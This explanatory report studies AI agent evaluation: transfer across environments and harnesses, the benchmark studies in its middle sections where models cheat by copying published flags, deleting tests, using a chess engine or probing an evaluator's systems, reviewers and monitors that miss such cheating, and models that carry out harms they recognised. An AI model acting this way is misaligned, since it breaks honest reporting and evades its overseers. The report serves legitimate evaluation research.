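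Training carried over far better within one environment. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the larger model did on them before training. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised that model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks raised it to 81.4, so the easy tasks produced 94% of the gain that the hard tasks did. In SearchQA, the share was about 64%.

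The WebShop agent's results on harder shopping tasks show that it learned more than the answers to its practice tasks, but not whether it learned a general ability to find things. An agent that has learned this shop's commands and page layout will do better on hard tasks as well as easy ones. An evaluator who tested it only on harder shopping tasks could therefore easily mistake knowledge of one shop for a wider ability.

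Some of what the agents learned does seem to be general. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points without any practice in WebShop. In the example Xi and colleagues show, the untrained model typed the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details, a skill that helps wherever there is a search engine.

Training in BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and the other four environments don't, so Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. That would be a clear case of an environment-specific pattern, but the smaller model's results don't fit the explanation. Its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same kind of training, even though it no longer had the list either. Removing the list from BabyAI, or adding one to WebShop,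 would test the explanation directly.

### Training in more than one environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. It usually kept most of what it had learned in the first. For example, it scored 86.5 in WebShop after training there, and 86.3 after further training in TextCraft.

They conclude that training in several environments substantially improves generalization. Their full results give little support for this in environments the agent has never seen. Averaged over the 20 pairs of training environments, the gain in the three remaining environments is about 3.8 points, only slightly more than the 3.4 points after training in a single environment. Individual results vary widely. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 24.5 points, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered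 the BabyAI score by 17.4. A model trained in all five environments did well in all of them, but there was no unfamiliar environment left to test it in.

Two environments may be too few. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes training agents to use software tools in 50, 75 and 85 simulated environments. Scores on a separate tool-use benchmark rose with each increase. The paper interprets the smaller last gain as diminishing returns, but the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before.

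### Larger models

These transfer experiments used small models from 2024 and trained each copy intensively in just one or two environments. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable and have had much more varied training, so the 5% figure is a poor estimate for them. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment on those models, because developers rarely publish a full list of their training environments.

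Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForgeRL*, ran a similar test on a model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets, using a harness called ZeroClaw. Its score on a separate benchmark of such tasks rose by 13.5 points with ZeroClaw, 3.3 with another harness, OpenClaw, and 4.6 with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. About a quarter to a third of the gain therefore carried over to the other harnesses. That is a larger share than in most of the small-model experiments, but the change in environment was also smaller, since only the harness was new.

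There are signs that leading models pick up environment-specific patterns too. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are tests that ask a model to infer the rule behind a puzzle made of colored grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles that represented each color by a number. The prompt didn't name the test or explain the numbers, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colors the test uses. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material. The foundation also believes that leading models had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether on purpose or not. Each official test puzzle was still new, so such practice would raise scores without memorized answers, though the color names don't show by how much.

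The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid, has at most seven kinds of action, and gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person playing for the first time. In March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on games that are not public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

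That is good evidence that a leading model can learn the rules of unfamiliar games, which the small-model experiments gave no reason to expect. It is weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar interfaces, because every game uses the same kind of grid and controls, and developers can practice on the public games.

### One model in several harnesses

A model can also become specialized to the harness it was trained with. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested open models on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with four harnesses. Two of the models had been trained on recordings of agents working in only one of them, OpenHands. The table compares both with the models they started from.

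| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

Training raised the Nebius model's score by 24.5 points with OpenHands, 19.2 with Claude Code, 8.2 with OpenCode and 6.4 with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness of about 100 lines. The gains with OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which differ more from OpenHands, were about a quarter to a third of the OpenHands gain, much as in the office tasks. Thangarajah and colleagues describe the model's fall from 49.7% to 20.4% as a collapse, but the gains are a fairer comparison because the untrained version also did worst with mini-SWE-agent.

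The SWE-Lego model gained 29.6 points with the unfamiliar mini-SWE-agent, more than the 23.6 it gained with OpenHands, so at least some of what it learned about repairing software evidently works outside its training harness. It scored 8.4% with OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't parse the format in which the model wrote its commands, and most attempts therefore contained no usable action. Writing commands in only that format is a narrow pattern, and it hid the model's broader ability to repair software.

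Stronger general-purpose models seem to depend less on the harness, at least in coding. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models with three harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same harness, while switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

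With only 45 tasks, this comparison could miss a real difference of a dozen points. So the researchers ran four of the models on the rest of the benchmark, and could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. But Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse with OpenCode than with the other two, perhaps because OpenCode doesn't let a model continue when its reply reaches the length limit.

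*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three open models with three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%. But one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one harness than with the other two.

A poorly fitting harness can hold back even a leading model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) calls the harness critical and says that friction between model and harness accounts for much of the gap between developers' published scores and the scores other people get when they try to reproduce them. Using a simple harness designed to reduce that friction, the researchers matched or beat the published scores in 61 of 66 cases, allowing for chance.

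The harness makes a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3 than in most of these coding comparisons. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a setup called a Provider Adapter, EconoTimes reported in October 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. One setting kept the model's reasoning from earlier steps, and the other compressed the history when it became too long.

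Memory probably explains much of this contrast. A coding agent that loses its earlier reasoning can reread the files it has edited, but an agent in an unexplained game may have nowhere to look up the rules it worked out ten moves ago. An experiment in *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) fits this explanation. Lewis changed how a coding harness shortens old results and how it responds when the agent gets stuck. The change helped when the model had little room for its history. With plenty of room, results with and without the change were close on two of the three benchmarks.

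### What a score belongs to

If a score stays about the same across harnesses, it is reasonable to attribute it to the model, but a score that moves by 37 points, as GPT-6 Astra's did, depends on both the model and the harness. The 99.9% score can still support a claim about what the model *can* do, by Harding and Sharadin's definition, as long as the harness isn't playing the games for it. But it can't support a prediction of how the same model will perform in a product that discards its reasoning after each step.

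Comparisons between companies often mix up differences between models with differences in test setup. In September 2026, four developers published scores between 67.4% and 75.4% for new models on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that these scores came from different setups, which were only partly disclosed. On another benchmark, AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its model Opus 5, and Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Marie suspects differences in the harness, tools, budgets, scoring or benchmark version. A buyer who doesn't know what differed can't tell which score to expect.

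Developers can also fit the harness too closely to a test. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games with the official harness and 95.35% with this one. Part of the gain came from giving the model a second run, with more reasoning, on any game that scored below 80 and keeping the higher score. Anyone can study the public games, so the result doesn't show how well the harness would do on private ones.

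Coding offers clearer examples. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) took harnesses that automatic methods had tuned on one benchmark and tested them on another. With the harnesses from two rival methods, the agent did worse than with its original harness. The paper's own harness raised scores in all five of the other model setups tested, by 2.3 to 10.1 points. *TransHarness* (2026) reports another harness-tuning method that improved results on the tasks used for tuning but lowered them on DeepSWE. A tuned harness therefore needs testing on new tasks as much as a trained model does.

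### Holding out whole environments

An evaluator has to set aside entire environments before training starts to find out whether success extends beyond one environment. Setting aside a type of task is easier but shows less. In *EnvHarness* (2026), for instance, an agent learned from every type of ALFWorld task except one and then attempted the missing type. If the missing type was cleaning, the agent still worked in a familiar kind of household, with familiar commands and the same reply to every invalid action. This test can show that a skill carries over from heating to cleaning, but an agent that depends on ALFWorld's replies would also pass.

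The held-out environments should differ from the training ones in features that the agent might depend on, such as the background knowledge it needs, what it sees, which actions it has, the feedback it gets, how the environment marks success, and the harness. Developers must also avoid using these environments to make any choice during training. If they train ten versions of a model and keep the one that does best in the held-out shop, they have used that shop to select the model.

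Two environments can look different and still have nearly the same rules. ARC-AGI-3 describes a check for this, which is whether one program can solve both games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions take 100 lines each and a joint one takes 90, the games are too similar. The check compares the games' rules, so an evaluator who also wants to know how a model handles unfamiliar interfaces would have to vary the screen and controls as well.

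The evaluator then tests the model in the held-out environment before and after training elsewhere. A third measurement, from a copy trained in the held-out environment itself, shows how much there was to gain:

share carried over = (score after training elsewhere − score before training) ÷ (score after training there − score before training)

This ratio is (47.07 − 28.59) ÷ (86.50 − 28.59), or about 32%, for training in SearchQA and testing in WebShop, and about −4% for training in WebShop and testing in ALFWorld.

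A low share may have an unrelated cause. The SWE-Lego model failed with OpenCode because of unreadable commands, which an evaluator could see in a log of its actions. To find out which feature an agent depends on, the evaluator can change one feature at a time, for example by keeping the shop and renaming its commands, or by keeping the commands and shuffling the search results.

The number of held-out environments limits how far the conclusion reaches. Suppose an evaluator picks k environments at random from the range that the claim covers and averages the model's success rate in each. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit for the average over the whole range, with 95% confidence:

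lower limit = measured average − √(ln 20 ÷ 2k)

With 5 environments, evaluators must subtract 55 percentage points, so even a perfect average guarantees only 45%. With 100 environments, they subtract 12 points. The formula allows for the greatest possible variation in results, and evaluators can often subtract less when the environments give similar scores. Adding tasks to the same 5 environments makes each environment's score more precise but doesn't reduce the 55 points.

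## Passing the marker without doing the task

An agent can sometimes satisfy an environment's rule for marking success without doing the task. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and an automatic marker runs tests on the result. The agent may pass by removing the check that was failing, or by finding the official repair online and copying it. Neither would show that the agent can repair the program.

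Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call both of these cheating. They work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. By their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The model doesn't need to intend any deception, or even to know that it is breaking a rule. They distinguish two kinds of cheating:

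- **Solution contamination:** the agent gets hold of information during the test that improperly reveals the answer.
- **Grader gaming:** the agent produces something that the automatic marker accepts but that doesn't do what the task intended.

### Cases from old test logs

CAISI used an AI tool to search its past test logs for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 got the flag from a solution published online, and one in which o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a later version of the program it was supposed to fix, in which the bug was already fixed. o4-mini passed five tasks by removing checks from the code or adding special handling for the test cases.

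These successes were rare. CAISI found solution contamination in 0.3% of Cybench logs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs, and grader gaming in another 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. The rate rose to 4.8% on its private version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to use a particular software flaw to produce an effect such as making a server stop responding. Several models stopped the server with a crude attack that didn't involve the flaw. Only a few of the 15 tasks had such a loophole, but several models found the same ones, so the rate depends heavily on how well the benchmark's makers closed the loopholes.

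Failed attempts were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag, but none succeeded. Some models also edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the marker restores the original tests before marking.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

Later studies found much more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 Cybench puzzles of medium difficulty, along with internet access and a search tool. Each model tried each puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models passed 210 runs (41.5%), but they cheated in 78 of those passes (37.1%). The researchers call the share of runs passed without cheating the solve rate, which was 26.1%.

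In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of its own hacking tests. The analysis counts as cheating any action that goes outside a task's scope or breaks its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not it works. All five models tried this, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

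In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that covers 20 models on 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Source | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Runs that passed because of cheating | 0.3% |
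| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule against cheating | Runs that passed and involved cheating | 15.4% |
| The same runs | Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% |
| The same runs | Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% |
| AISI | Runs with any attempt to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | Runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks | 0.8% to 62.8% |

CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, so the comparable figure is 15.4% (78 of 506 runs), not 37.1%. That is still about 50 times CAISI's rate. Different definitions explain some of the gap. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a web search as cheating if it named the competition or puzzle, even if the agent found nothing useful, while CAISI counted only runs that passed because of the cheating. CAISI's figures are also lower bounds, since its tool may have missed cases.

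Newer models and easier searching probably help explain the gap too. CAISI's four Cybench cases all came from o3 and GPT-5, two of the more recent and capable models in its logs. The 2026 study used even later models and gave them a ready-made search tool, and 161 of its 167 runs with cheating involved the web. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already have discouraged cheating, but this can't explain the gap with CAISI, which admits that its Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up solutions.

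However, instructions make a large difference to how often models try to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues tested a plain rule against cheating and then a sterner version that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Three of their models also appear in AISI's analysis, so the table compares how often each one tried to cheat.

| Model | No rule | Plain rule | Threat of failure | AISI's tests |
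|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% | 9.1% |

Each figure in the first three columns comes from only 23 runs, so one run changes it by 4.3 percentage points. Even so, a paragraph of instructions reduced GPT-5.4's cheating from more than half of its runs to two.

The stern instructions also changed how models cheated. Across all 22 models, the number of runs in which the agent cheated through the web fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which it looked for answers in the test's own files and systems rose from 15 to 20. Seven models did the latter only under the stern instructions. Blocking the web would prevent most of the cheating in this study, but CAISI notes that agents also have legitimate uses for the internet, such as installing software or reading documentation. CAISI now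 runs its coding tests offline and allows software installation and approved websites in its hacking tests.

Gray Swan's rates are the hardest to compare with the others, because its definition also covers agents that overstep their authority. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using. That is a serious fault in an assistant, but it has little to do with whether a Cybench score is too high. The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

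### Reading the transcripts

Most of these rates depend on transcript review. A transcript records what an agent wrote, which actions it took and the results of those actions. A person can't read thousands of them closely, so evaluators usually have language models flag suspicious passages, which the evaluators then check.

An AI reviewer needs to be told what counts as cheating on each task. In hacking puzzles, for example, reading a secret file may be the goal of a legitimate attack or a way to skip the attack. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. Clearer task rules also reduced false alarms. CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional information about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. CAISI also combines the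 verdicts of several AI reviewers, because each occasionally makes mistakes.

When cheating is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most of a reviewer's flags wrong. Suppose 30 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and a reviewer catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the honest runs. It will flag 27 cheating runs and about 199 honest ones, so only about 12% of its flags will be right. Evaluators who reported the flags without checking them would overstate the number of cheating runs more than sevenfold.

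Long transcripts cause the opposite error. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI reviewer often missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for telltale words and commands, had the reviewer reconsider what the program found, and had a person settle the remaining disagreements.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a test of how well AI reviewers find cheating by agents that do AI research. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, gives the results. The 169 transcripts contain an average of 264 commands each, and typically only one of them is a cheat. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, got an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100 for picking out the exact commands:

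F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged commands that are cheating, and recall is the share of cheating commands that the reviewer flags. If both were equal, a score of 64.88 would mean about a third of the flags were wrong and the reviewer missed about a third of the cheating. Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether a transcript contains any cheating, so reviewers may do better at the simpler job. Researchers also inserted the cheating into 128 of the transcripts, and inserted cheating may be easier or harder to spot than real cheating.

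Evaluators can find an attempt to cheat without knowing whether it affected the score. *BenchShield* (2026) reports this kind of cheating, also called reward hacking, in 314 of 456 transcripts, but ordinary logs almost never showed whether an attempt had reached the score calculation. To find out, evaluators need to record what happens inside the marking system as well as what the agent does.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40%.

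A low rate of detected cheating may also mean that a model has become better at hiding it. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that penalizing whatever a monitor catches during training can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR was partly reassured because the cheating was so easy to see, and says it might worry more about a future model that showed much less cheating.

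*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent takes one, without relying on a reviewer's judgment. This gives a firm count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but an agent that found a different one could still go undetected.

### When the marker checks too little

An agent can also work honestly and pass with a flawed solution because the marker doesn't detect the flaws. Reviewing transcripts for cheating won't catch this, because the agent did nothing suspicious.

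In March 2026, METR published a study of what project maintainers think of code that passes SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts. Four of them, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the automatic tests. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

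Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points lower than their automatic scores.

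Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program, so the tests had passed faulty code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A poorly written repair is still evidence that a model can fix bugs, but it is also evidence that a project couldn't use the model's work as it stands.

METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The human baseline of 68% may also be too high, because maintainers could have recognized changes that their projects had already accepted. If so, the adjusted scores are too low.

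OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after an audit found some tests too lax and others too strict. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, and the best score on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed these and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced software engineers also reviewed them, five to a task, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

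The two reviews differed most on lax tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI agents named in 4.1%. The true share may be higher still, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts and could have missed tasks where a lax test let wrong solutions pass.

The audit also casts doubt on some of the successes. With 200 broken tasks, 531 sound ones remain. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so at least 56 of its passes must be on broken tasks, even if it solves every sound one. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Passing a broken task doesn't by itself show that the model wrote a good repair. It may have done so, but it may also have written an incomplete one, guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original code in training.

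### What a pass by cheating shows

How evaluators count the runs in which a model cheated can greatly change the result. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It got three very different estimates from the same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
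| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure, its standard method, treats the model as unable to do any task it cheated on, while counting it as success treats the model as able to do all of them. Leaving those runs out avoids both assumptions, but here it left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

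Rerunning the same tasks with a rule against cheating is more informative. Kouremetis and colleagues did this, and the table shows the four models with the most passes gained by cheating.

| Model | No rule: passes | Of these, without cheating | Plain rule: passes | Of these, without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 19 | 14 |
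| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 10 |

The researchers describe GPT-5.4's first score as inflated fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. But when the instructions forbade cheating, it solved nine puzzles with no cheating detected, so it had evidently taken shortcuts on puzzles it could solve. Across all models, the plain rule against cheating raised the solve rate from 26.1% to 36.0%. On that evidence, the original pass rate of 41.5% overstated what the models could do by about 5 or 6 points rather than 15.

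This estimate is uncertain. Each model tried each puzzle once per set of instructions, and the researchers say that differences of up to four puzzles could be due to chance. The audit may have missed some cheating. The puzzles also come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so a model that never searched the web could still have reproduced a published solution from its training data.

In other cases, the model stops succeeding when it stops using the shortcut. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had GPT-6 Astra play chess against a leading chess program in a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. When Hoang changed the wording to "your own reasoning", it used the engine in only one of ten games and lost nine. The wins therefore showed that the model could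 operate a chess engine, but not that it could play at that level itself. The losses don't show that it plays badly, since even the best human players lose to leading chess programs.

Hoang argues that the model may not have knowingly broken a rule, because "your ability" could reasonably include the tools it had. That matters for judging its honesty, but not for measuring how well it chooses moves, because the engine chose the moves.

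Taking a shortcut can require real ability, though often not the ability being tested. Copying a published flag takes some skill at searching, which is useful in many jobs but won't help against a system whose secrets are unpublished. Occasionally the shortcut requires the very ability that worries the evaluator. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that a setup error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Marking the run only as "failed" would hide the most important thing that happened in it, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities should record such attempts separately from the score.

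Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability supports treating the two separately. A model that copies a flag isn't trying to solve the puzzle, so the run is weak evidence about whether it could. Where the flag can be replaced, an evaluator could put in a new one and rerun the test. Like changing the numbers in a word problem, this would expose an agent that copied the published flag, but not one that followed the published method.

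## Safe answers that depend on the context

In the Cybench study, agents cheated far less when their instructions forbade it, so the same model can behave well or badly depending on the context. This matters most when the correct answer is a safe choice, such as refusing a harmful request or asking before deleting a file. A developer who sees a model make the safe choice in a test needs to know whether it will also do so in ordinary use.

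### Knowing, answering and acting

A model *recognizes* the safe option if it can identify it when asked about the situation. It *answers* safely if it picks that option, or refuses in words, during a test. It *acts* safely if it takes the safe option while doing real work with tools. Recognition is evidence about what a model can do, which may differ from what it reliably does when it acts.

*SEAM* (2026) compares how often agents that use websites recognize a harm with how often they carry it out, on tasks where the harm becomes clear only from facts on different screens. When the researchers asked reasoning models about the pages, the models said to stop on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks but only 9% to 15% of matched harmless tasks, so they weren't objecting to everything. When the models had to do the tasks themselves, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms. In 81% to 89% of those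 cases, they had said to stop when asked. Agents went ahead 17 to 27 percentage points less often when the key fact was on the record in front of them.

Refusing in words doesn't guarantee safe action either. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested 2,304 prompts in chat and with tools, and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its safety with tools. In some cases, a model with tools acted unsafely on up to 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse in words and still carry out the forbidden action.

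According to *AURA-Eval* (2026), leading models generally take fewer unsafe actions when their reasoning explicitly assesses the risk. The assessment may not be the cause, because an obvious danger could lead to both the assessment and the safer action.

### Making the safe choice harmful

A counterfactual variant can show whether a model chooses an option because of its consequences or because it looks cautious. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested 12 models this way on 351 scenarios from PacifAIst, a multiple-choice safety benchmark. In these scenarios, an AI system may have to sacrifice itself to protect people, divide a scarce resource, or choose between deception and failing at its goal. The original scenario and options stayed the same, but Gemini 3 Flash wrote an update to each scenario that made the original safe choice harmful and another option the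 best one.

In one scenario, from a smaller set that the researchers wrote by hand, a file server is writing an unusual amount of data when an archiving job is scheduled, so the safe choice is to log this and wait. In the update, the process has overwritten thousands of files with scrambled data and renamed them, as ransomware does, so the agent should now stop it immediately.

For comparison, Choi and Kwon also updated 200 questions from two commonsense benchmarks so that a different answer became correct. They then calculated:

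brittleness rate = items where the model keeps its original choice after the update ÷ items where its original choice was correct

If a model gets 90 originals right and keeps the old choice on 27 of them after the update, its rate is 30%. Other wrong answers don't count, so the rate measures only persistence.

| Model | Correct on original safety items | Brittleness on safety items | Brittleness on commonsense items |
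|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.2% | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.8% | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 87.2% | 32.4% | 15.1% |

All 12 models were more brittle on the safety items. The average gap was 17.4 points (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 26.1). It was still 13.9 points without Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest score on the original items and was also the most brittle. In the scenarios about scarce resources, every model got more than 90% of the originals right, but brittleness ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%, so a high score on the originals was a poor predictor of whether a model would adapt.

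The two kinds of item also differed in how clear their updates had to be. Gemini's instructions for the commonsense questions required an update that clearly supported one new answer, while the safety updates could leave an ethically complex choice. Choi and Kwon argue that this should have made the commonsense updates easier to follow, and yet brittleness was lower there. But easier updates would lower brittleness, so the difference in clarity could explain part of the gap in brittleness.

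A further experiment with 73 matched pairs partly addresses this problem. Each pair matched a safety scenario with an ordinary one that had the same template, number of options and answer positions, and about the same length. Across four models, counting only pairs where the model got both originals right, persistence was 11.9 points higher in the safety scenarios (interval 6.4 to 17.4). The same models had an average gap of 14.3 points in the main comparison, so matching removed only a small part of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B accounted for most of the difference, and Qwen3-32B showed none. A language model screened the pairs but no person checked them, and the safety scenarios may have had higher stakes.

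Misunderstanding the update explains only a minority of the cases in which models kept a choice that had become harmful. Choi and Kwon asked three models what the original choice would now lead to, and the models predicted the harm in 271 of the 320 cases where they had kept that choice. GPT-5.4 was right 94% of the time both when it kept its choice and when it adapted.

### When keeping the old answer is reasonable

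A change in context can change the right answer, so the answer key has to change too. Two people checked 88 of the safety updates and, after settling their disagreements, judged 83 valid. Even when an update is valid, calling the old answer an error assumes that the update is true and that the immediate consequences determine what is right.

In real use, an agent often can't tell whether a report is true. If acting on a false report would do four times as much harm as ignoring a true one, the agent should act only if it is more than 80% sure the report is true. When Choi and Kwon told seven models that the updates were unverified, average brittleness rose from 25.0% to 44.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Much of that increase may be sensible caution. But when they told the models that the updates were verified, the average was still 22.5%, so doubt about the facts can't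 explain most of the original 25.0%.

Doubt about the update seems to explain part of Claude Sonnet 4.6's result. Of its 21 written explanations, 14 rejected the update as invented or manipulative, compared with 2 of 73 from nine other models. In the hand-written scenarios, where the new facts came from monitors and sensors, Sonnet never kept the harmful choice. Those scenarios also differed in other ways, such as offering concrete commands instead of broad ethical choices.

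A model may also keep its answer on principle. In 76% of the explanations that Choi and Kwon analyzed, the model ruled out a type of action whatever the circumstances. Many people would want this in scenarios about deceiving human overseers, because a model that drops the rule whenever it hears a good enough story is easy to manipulate. Choi and Kwon acknowledge that their method may count principled refusals as brittle. Principle is a weaker defense of fixed answers in scenarios about dividing a scarce resource, where brittleness was highest, because no option there has to involve deception.

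Choi and Kwon tested only updates that they treated as true, so a model that treated every update as true would have a brittleness rate of zero, even though anyone could use a false update to lead it to cause harm. A pair of variants would be a better test, as with the small and rotten kiwis. One would give a well-supported reason to change the choice and the other a poorly supported one, and only a model that used the evidence would get both right.

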